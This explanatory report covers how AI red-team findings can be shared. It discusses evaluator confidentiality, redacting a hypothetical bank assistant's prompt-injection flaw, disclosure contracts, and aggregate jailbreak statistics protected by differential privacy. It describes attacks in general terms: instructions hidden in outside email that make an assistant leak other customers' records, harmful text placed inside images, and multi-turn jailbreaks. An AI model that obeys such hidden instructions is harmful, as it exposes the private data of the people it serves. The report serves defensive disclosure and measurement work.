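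Evaluators have begun to write common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, last updated in December 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1 alongside testing guidance from American drug and nuclear regulators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of governments, issued guidance for third-party evaluators in July, but it does not cover red-team testing. Hired red teams therefore still settle many of these questions in individual contracts.

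The nonprofit evaluator METR has published some of its confidentiality rules. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. Staff may not comment on AI developers using non-public information. METR also warns them against confirming that it *doesn't* have access to something, because that reveals information by exclusion. Similarly, if a security firm publishes a finding about an unnamed bank and is asked whether any of ten banks was the client, it should decline to comment on all ten. Denying nine and declining to comment on the tenth would suggest that the tenth was the client.

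### When one client's flaw threatens another

Suppose the firm that tested the bank also tested an insurer last year. The insurer's assistant uses the same model and reads incoming mail, so the same email would probably work there. The firm can't warn the insurer without breaking its contract with the bank. If criminals later use the attack, the insurer may ask why its own security firm didn't warn it.

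If the firm still works for the insurer, it can include hidden instructions in the next test. That would produce a separate finding that belongs to the insurer and reveals nothing about the bank. If the insurer's contract has ended, the firm has to ask the bank for permission to warn the insurer. The bank might reasonably hesitate, because the insurer could guess where the warning came from.

Strict secrecy can prevent the firm from noticing the problem. If it separated its projects as METR does, one team would know about the bank's flaw and another would know how the insurer's assistant worked, but nobody would know both. The firm could let one senior employee see a short description of every finding, with the type of attack, the model and the access the attack requires. That employee could then spot a match without seeing any client's data.

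### Microsoft's lessons from its own products

Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) avoids much of this conflict because Microsoft both employed the testers and owned the products. It presents eight general lessons and five case studies drawn from the more than 80 operations Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024.

In two case studies, Microsoft describes flaws in products it doesn't name. One product, a model that accepts images as well as text, refused harmful requests typed as text but followed them when testers put the words in an image. The other, a video application, used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing tool, and an attacker could exploit it to reach internal systems.

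These case studies are useful even without the names. A company with a similar video application can check its own version of FFmpeg, and a developer can try putting text in images. But readers can't tell how many of the 100 products had either flaw, or whether Microsoft picked typical cases or unusually interesting ones. Microsoft chose the cases itself, but an outside firm would need permission from many clients to publish a similar collection.

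### What OpenAI and Anthropic published about each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results on the same day in August. Each company chose its own tests and wrote its own report. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than its own o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks.

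Naming the models made the results much more useful to customers than an anonymous case study would have been. Naming them was also easier than it would be for a hired red team, because the tests used invented scenarios that put no customer's data at risk, and each company had as much to lose from unfair treatment as the other.

The companies published examples but not every prompt and answer. Outsiders could run similar tests on the same models, but not under identical conditions, because each company had relaxed some external safeguards for the other's testers. Readers also had to trust two competitors to choose fair tests. Publishing all the harmless prompts would have helped readers judge whether the tests were fair, and an independent tester could have checked the dangerous ones.

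### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the speed of research, not resistance to attack, but it shows how redaction affects a reader's ability to check a conclusion. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

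Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

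Readers could still examine the estimate based on benchmark scores. METR estimated that those scores had recently been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The spread of these estimates helps readers judge how much the public part of the argument can support.

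They couldn't do the same for bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR found none that would stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Mowshowitz also thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all support the same conclusion.

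In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the public version to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report. The public version was therefore enough for readers who trusted METR's estimate, but it didn't let them test that estimate. In September, before the assessment came out, Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment.

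Wording can mislead readers even when every published statement is true. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

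The bank could do something similar by announcing that the email attack failed in most attempts. That would be true, since the attack leaked data in 14 of 50 attempts. But if each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent ten emails would have about a 96% chance of getting someone's data.

The three examples withheld different things, and readers could check different parts of them.

| | What was missing | Who decided | What readers could check |
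|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | Product names and most individual findings | Microsoft | Whether their own products had the flaws described |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The full set of prompts and answers | Each company, for its own tests | Similar tests on the same public models |
| METR on Anthropic, 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Anthropic | The benchmark estimate, its range and a list of missing evidence |

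### Redacting the bank's finding

Suppose the bank lets its testers publish the email attack as long as nobody can trace it to the bank. The testers could redact the finding in five steps, each of which protects the bank but removes information that other defenders could use.

| Step | Result | What other defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove names | No bank, staff, customers or internal tool names | A way to ask the bank questions |
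| Generalize the sector | "A company that answers customer email" | A clear signal that banks are affected |
| Rebuild the flaw | The same attack on a test assistant with invented customers | Evidence of how it worked against the bank's own defenses |
| Delay release | Publication three months later, without the test date | Three months in which to protect themselves |
| Try to identify the bank | More details removed if someone succeeds | Whatever context those details gave |

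Removing the bank's name may not be enough to hide its identity, because the hidden passage may also mention the bank's internal tools. If the testers replace the tools' names with generic ones, they should run the attack again, since a small change in wording can change the success rate.

**Generalizing the sector** removes context that readers need. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating why an evaluation was developed, which risks it tests for and the contexts to which its results apply. Testers can keep most of this context by describing what the assistant can do instead of who owns it. A hospital or an airline will learn more from "an assistant that reads outside email and can open any customer's record" than from "a bank's assistant".

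**Rebuilding the flaw** means connecting the same model to a made-up mailbox and a few hundred invented customers. The testers have to do this before the developer adjusts its filter, or the attack may barely work. If the rebuilt assistant leaks data in 9 of 50 attempts, compared with 14 of 50 at the bank, that doesn't show that the systems differ, because the bank's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 42%.

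The rebuilt system also helps testers locate the flaw. If the attack works without any of the bank's settings, other customers of the same developer are probably at risk. If it doesn't, the cause may be specific to the bank's product, in which case publishing would expose the bank more and help others less.

**Delaying release** gives the developer time to fix the flaw and makes it harder to match the finding with a known test. But if attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw each month, they have about a 14% chance over a three-month delay. A delay is therefore much easier to justify if the testers have already told the developer and any other developers whose models are vulnerable.

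Someone who wasn't involved in the test should try to identify the bank from the redacted report, using only public information. Suppose 300 companies around the world fit the redacted description, but the security firm's website lists twenty customers and only one of them has an assistant that answers email. The firm's name on the report would then identify the bank, even though the text never mentions a bank. To avoid this, the firm could ask CERT/CC to publish the finding without naming it, or publish findings from several clients together.

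If the bank is still identifiable, the testers should remove the least useful detail first. They can usually remove the country, because the attack works the same way everywhere. They should remove the model and version last, since other companies need those details to judge whether they are at risk.

The published finding might then read: "On a test system, an assistant built on this version of the model followed instructions hidden in outside email and revealed other customers' records in 9 of 50 attempts. Restricting the assistant to the sender's own records prevented the leak." The testers could send the exact passage privately to companies that need to retest their products. The UK AI Security Institute, summarizing the Canadian article, calls a similar approach "selective disclosure", which means stating a test's purpose and method clearly while withholding hazardous data and jailbreak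 details.

### Contract clauses that permit sharing by default

A client that decides about publication after a test will be most tempted to refuse when the flaw is serious. Getting consent before the test reduces this problem. A bank, for example, could agree that the testers may publish a redacted version of a finding 90 days after reporting the flaw. Within the first 30 days, the bank could ask them to remove details that might identify it or help attackers, but it couldn't block the whole finding just because it was embarrassing.

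Clients would want something in return for letting a security firm publish redacted findings about their systems. The firm could give clients that agree early access to the redacted findings from all the others that agree. Clients that refused would pay the same price but receive only their own results, which would discourage companies from taking warnings without contributing any. Some clients would still need an exemption, such as a company whose product is so unusual that any useful description of a finding would identify the company.

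The clause should also cover withdrawal. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR called this an improvement on earlier deals, in which companies had to approve certain reports. But any participant could leave silently before approving the release of its information. If a red-team firm's clients could do the same, its published findings would make AI products look safer than they are.

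**A right to notify the model's supplier** should take effect before the right to publish. If the attack works on a rebuilt system that contains nothing of the client's, the testers could have a week to send the supplier the prompt, the model version and the success rate, without naming the client. In the original example, the bank told its developer even though the contract had no such clause, but another client might not bother once it had limited its own assistant's access.

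The clause should also let the testers notify other developers if the attack works on their models. The client's supplier has little reason to tell those developers, and the testers may be the only people who know. The supplier could block these notifications by demanding an NDA before it accepts a report, so the testers should be free to report through CERT/CC instead.

**An independent reviewer of redactions** would read both versions and state whether the missing material changes the conclusion. METR (2026) did part of this job in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It received a version containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and it asked more than two dozen questions.

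A reviewer with extra access can find mistakes that the public can't. In its review of another Anthropic report, from February, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said the report's evidence was inadequate, although it agreed on other grounds that the risk was very low. The reviewer also needs a clear assignment. In its updated review of the same report, METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out.

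The reviewer also shouldn't depend on the client for future work. METR admits that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it challenged in the pilot. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A commercial firm that relies on its clients' fees would probably feel more pressure than METR. The client could pay the reviewer a fixed fee before testing begins and have no say in later assignments.

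Hiring a reviewer for every minor finding would cost too much. It would be cheaper for the testers to list what they removed. Sato, who works at METR, did this for a METR report that OpenAI had reviewed. The list included details of a checklist and some longer extracts from a model's reasoning, and Sato said the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone. For the bank's finding, the list could mention the hidden passage, the test date and the original success rate without revealing any of them. The bank and the testers would then need the reviewer only if they disagreed about a redaction, or if the flaw was serious enough that other companies would want a second opinion.

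## Aggregate statistics about red-team results

A client that won't let its testers publish a finding may still let them include it in aggregate statistics. Counts, rates and times calculated over many tests can show how well AI products resist attack without giving anyone a working prompt. But a total can accidentally reveal one client's result, and people often compare rates that measure different things.

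### Jailbreak times from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines results from two years of testing more than 30 advanced AI systems. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked, though the time an expert needed to find one varied widely.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
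|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | Roughly ten times as long |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first row, a publicly known attack succeeded against the older model 98% of the time. The newer model required a new and complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. These percentages measure how often the models complied, and a novice might not have been able to use the answers.

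More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. The institute found, using data from the 2025 agent competition, that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them.

The institute doesn't name the models or companies behind these results. Its charts use labels such as "Model A" or "Provider 1", and it withholds details of its most sensitive tests. Developers sometimes give it models before release or with altered safeguards, and they might be less willing to do so if poor results appeared under their names.

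The anonymity is imperfect. The capability chart shows each model's score on GPQA, a public science test, and developers often publish their own GPQA scores, so a reader could probably match some points to models. The institute also credits methods from OpenAI and Anthropic with improving safeguards, which makes those two companies the obvious guesses for who developed the better-defended model in the first row.

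The institute does name models when it publishes individual evaluations, such as its test of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. It planned regular editions of the Trends Report but doesn't seem to have published a second by early December 2026.

### What readers learn without the attacks

A developer can use the Trends Report to decide where to test. The third row gives a developer whose filters concentrate on biology a good reason to try other kinds of harmful request. The institute's testers found that some systems answered certain malicious requests even without a jailbreak.

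Policymakers can learn from aggregate statistics, without seeing any prompts, that they shouldn't expect safeguards to improve automatically as models become more capable. They can also see why open-weight models, which developers can't repair after release, need separate treatment.

A bank choosing a model can learn from aggregate statistics that the choice matters a great deal, but not which model to choose. For that it needs results that name the models, like those on FAR.AI's leaderboard or in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models by late 2026. A security firm that tests its clients' own products usually can't name them, so it has to publish totals instead.

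### How totals reveal individual results

Suppose a security firm announces that AI assistants at 9 of its 12 clients leaked data in testing. Three months later, after taking on a bank as a client, it updates the figure to 10 of 13. Anyone who knows that the bank was the only new client can tell that its assistant leaked data. If the new figure were 9 of 13, they could tell that the bank's assistant had passed.

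Members of a small group can do the same subtraction without waiting for an update. Suppose five developers report that they have 40 unfixed jailbreaks between them. If four of them add up their own counts and get 31, the fifth must have 9. Publishing an average instead doesn't prevent this. Suppose the mean of the five developers' average fix times is 20 days, so the five times add up to 100 days. Four developers whose times add up to 60 days can work out that the fifth averaged 40.

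Some totals reveal individual results even without outside knowledge. If 12 of 12 clients failed, every client on the firm's public customer list failed. If one developer supplies 950 of 1,000 findings, the total is a close estimate of that developer's own count. California's annual summary of AI incidents carries the same risk.

### Minimum group sizes

The simplest protection is a rule against publishing figures for small groups, such as those with fewer than ten clients. This would stop the firm from announcing that "one of our two insurers" had failed, but it wouldn't have protected the bank, because the published totals covered 12 and 13 clients, both above the limit. The firm should also wait until at least ten new clients have joined before updating the total. If the total then changed from 9 of 12 to 16 of 22, readers could work out that seven of the ten new clients had failed, but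 not which ones.

Breaking a total down by industry can also reveal a figure the firm meant to hide. Suppose the firm reports that 21 of 30 clients failed, including 10 of 14 banks and 8 of 13 hospitals, and hides the figure for its three insurers because the group is too small. Readers can subtract to find that all three insurers failed. To prevent this, the firm would have to merge the insurers with another group or hide a second figure.

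Minimum group sizes work poorly for the developers of the most advanced models because there are so few of them. A minimum of ten would prevent most statistics about these companies, while a minimum of five would still let four of them combine their results to work out the fifth's.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects contributors by adding random noise to a figure before publication. The noise limits how much the published figure can depend on any one client. Adding or removing a client's data changes the probability of each possible result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but requires more noise.

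For a count of clients that failed, the publisher can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. One client can change the count by at most 1, so noise of scale 1 gives an ε of 1 and a factor of about 2.7. If an outsider thought there was a 50% chance that the bank failed, one noisy count could raise that estimate to at most about 73%, even if the outsider knew every other client's result.

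The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t), so the noise is no larger than 3 about 95% of the time.

| True count | Published count, about 95% of the time | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 397 to 403 | Less than 1% |
| 4 | 1 to 7 | 75% |

A reader would hardly notice if noise changed a count of 400 by 3. But the same noise could change a count of 4 to 1, which could suggest that a problem is rare, or to 7, which could cause needless alarm.

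Noise of scale 1 is enough only if each client adds at most 1 to the count. If the firm counts findings instead, and one client can contribute up to 20, the same protection requires noise of scale 20. Repeated publication also weakens the protection, since someone can average the noisy figures. Twelve monthly reports about the same clients, each with an ε of 1, have a combined ε of 12, which allows a factor of more than 160,000. To keep the combined ε at 1 for the year, the firm would need noise of scale 12 in each report, which would make the published counts almost worthless with only 12 clients.

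### Adding numbers without revealing them

The methods above require someone to collect everyone's results first, but contributors may not trust anyone to do this. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that companies often refused to share figures on their losses from cyberattacks because the collector could be breached or disclose the data by accident.

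Secure multi-party computation removes the need for a trusted collector. In a simple version called secret sharing, each firm splits its number into random pieces. Suppose firms A, B and C had 4, 9 and 2 serious failures. Each firm picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, then chooses a third so that the last two digits of the three numbers' sum equal its failure count. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other firms.

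| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 4 | 37 | 81 | 86 | 04 |
| B splits 9 | 52 | 14 | 43 | 09 |
| C splits 2 | 68 | 95 | 39 | 02 |
| Last two digits of each column's sum | 57 | 90 | 68 | 15 |

Each firm adds the three pieces it holds and announces the last two digits of the sum. The announced numbers are 57, 90 and 68. They add up to 215, and the last two digits give the total number of failures, 15. Firm A has seen only one random-looking piece of B's number and one of C's, and it can learn nothing from either piece alone.

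If three firms use secure computation to add up their failures and get 15, Firm A can subtract its own 4 and learn that the other two had 11 between them. If B and C share their numbers with each other, they can work out A's exactly. Secure computation hides each firm's number during the calculation but doesn't limit what firms can infer from the total. It also doesn't detect false numbers. Adding noise to the total before revealing it could reduce the privacy problem, but with only three firms the noise would make the total too inaccurate to be useful.

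### MIT's SCRAM platform

MIT researchers built a platform called Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM) to measure losses from cyberattacks. Each company encrypts its data before submitting it, and the system calculates totals without decrypting individual entries. According to MIT News, every contributing company must then use its own secret key to help decrypt the result. Any company can therefore block the release of a result, and nobody ever holds a readable copy of all the data.

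MIT's press release, as republished by Finadium, says seven companies took part, with an average of 50,000 employees and $24 billion in revenue, and contributed data on 50 security incidents. The research paper, *SCRAM* (2020), reports six companies and 49 incidents.

The platform linked the companies' losses to the security measures that had failed. MIT CSAIL's *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that three kinds of failure, including failure to prevent malware attacks, had each caused more than $1 million in total losses. The researchers also recommended looking more closely at how companies track their hardware and control traffic at the edges of their networks. A security chief could use these results to decide where to spend money without learning which company had suffered which attack.

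In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty used linear programming, which finds values that satisfy a set of constraints, to show that even SCRAM's published totals exposed sensitive information about individual companies. Magrefty also found that existing protections, including differential privacy, were inadequate for groups as small as SCRAM's.

The thesis proposes two alternatives. One turns a number into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had more than five incidents, and randomizes some of the answers. The other groups similar values and publishes a summary of each group. Both lose detail but are meant to preserve the overall pattern better than ordinary noise would.

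The Frontier Model Forum's six signatories could use a similar system to calculate how long they take to fix jailbreaks. They would submit only numbers, so the system would never hold a working attack. But they would have the same privacy problem as SCRAM, because there would be about as many participants.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Accurate success rates can mislead when they are measured differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published study in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The study's researchers had allowed the first method 392 answers per harmful request and counted it as successful if the best answer qualified, but allowed the second only one answer. With 392 independent tries, even a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once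 about 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then asked an older model, Llama 2, each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times without any jailbreak. It complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries, although the two studies used different methods to judge success.

Some of those questions weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of ten questions about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model answered it. A high success rate on such questions is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

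Grading errors can make equally vulnerable models look different. Most large tests use an AI judge to decide whether an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's leaderboard, is unusually open about its automated judge's errors. People checked 600 of the judge's decisions and found that it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those error rates, a true success rate of 50% would appear as about 39%, and a true rate of 1% as about 3%.

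FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a subject area. If the judge's error rates were the same for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average, so FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

**Test conditions** can change a model's ranking. Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and then with longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates for single messages (2.19% and 2.74%), but in longer conversations the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered its rate in conversations by almost 45 percentage points. A customer who doesn't know which setting a product uses can't tell which rate applies.

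**Testers' skill and effort** affect red-team results as much as the model does. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found 18 universal jailbreaks (1.8%). An experienced red-teamer then designed 500 combinations for the same model, and 231 of them (46%) were universal.

Time measurements have a similar weakness. UKTN (2025) reported the UK institute's increase from 10 minutes to seven hours as "a roughly 40-fold improvement", but the figure comes from one pair of models. The institute gave no margin of error, and another expert might have needed three hours or fifteen. The 10-minute result also depended on an attack that was already public. If someone published the seven-hour attack, the next tester could repeat it in minutes.

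**Clients choose whether to be tested**, so a security firm's figures may not represent companies in general. Careful companies are more likely to order a test, which would make the average product look safer than it is. Companies that have just had a breach also order tests, which would make it look less safe. A firm's failure rate can fall from one year to the next because old clients fixed their products or because new clients were better prepared. Microsoft's tests of its own products avoided this selection problem.

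Small samples add uncertainty. Even if the firm's 12 clients were a random sample, 9 failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 47% to 91%.

### What to publish with a rate

Testers could prevent much of this confusion by publishing a few details with each figure. The table compares the details that the Trends Report gives for its two models with those that FAR.AI gives for its leaderboard.

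| Detail | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | "Model A" and "Model B" | Seven named models, with their reasoning settings |
| Date | Models released between 2024 and 2025 | Tests in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026 |
| Effort | Expert time | Number of attack combinations and estimated cost |
| Definition of success | A high rate of compliance, with no stated threshold | More than 75% of requests in a subject area |
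| Grading errors | None given for these tests | Rates for missed successes and false alarms |
| Uncertainty | None given for these times | 95% confidence intervals |

Testers should also state the number of attempts, the access they had and whether the developer had switched off any filters. If they publish figures for a group of clients, they should explain how those clients came to be included. If they count jailbreaks, they should give the severity levels.

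Testers should report time to fix together with the number of flaws that remain unfixed. Suppose a developer fixes six jailbreaks in 10 days each and leaves four open for 200 days. The average for completed fixes is 10 days, which makes the developer look fast. Reporting that the developer fixed 60% within 30 days and that four remained open would be more informative. Testers should also report the attack success rate after the fix, as they should for a single finding.

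Each detail can make a client easier to identify. A firm with 12 clients might have to report the year of testing instead of the month, and combine several model versions. It should disclose these changes so that readers don't treat the result as more precise than it is.

### Decisions that statistics can support

Results that name the models are most useful for buying decisions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. Scoring both matters because a model could refuse every harmful request by refusing everything. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet a minimum standard before buying them and spend limited testing budgets on the weakest models and subject areas.

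Aggregate statistics can also help set the rules for sharing individual findings. If developers fix 90% of serious jailbreaks within 30 days, a year-long embargo is hard to justify. A high rate of duplicate reports from separate testers would also support a short embargo.

The number of findings is a poor measure of whether AI is becoming safer. A developer that doubles its testers will probably find more flaws even if its model hasn't changed. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* recommends judging cybersecurity policy by harm, such as financial losses and disrupted services, instead of by the number of vulnerabilities discovered. Harm is harder to count because some attacks go unnoticed, and the figures may not reflect the risk of a rare disaster until one happens. Policymakers therefore still need test results as an early warning.

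Engineers can't learn how to repair a particular flaw from aggregate statistics. Learning that 9 of 12 assistants leaked data might persuade another bank to test its own assistant, but the figure doesn't show where the attackers hid their instructions or what access made the leak possible. The model's developer can't use it to retest a filter either, because that requires the exact prompt.
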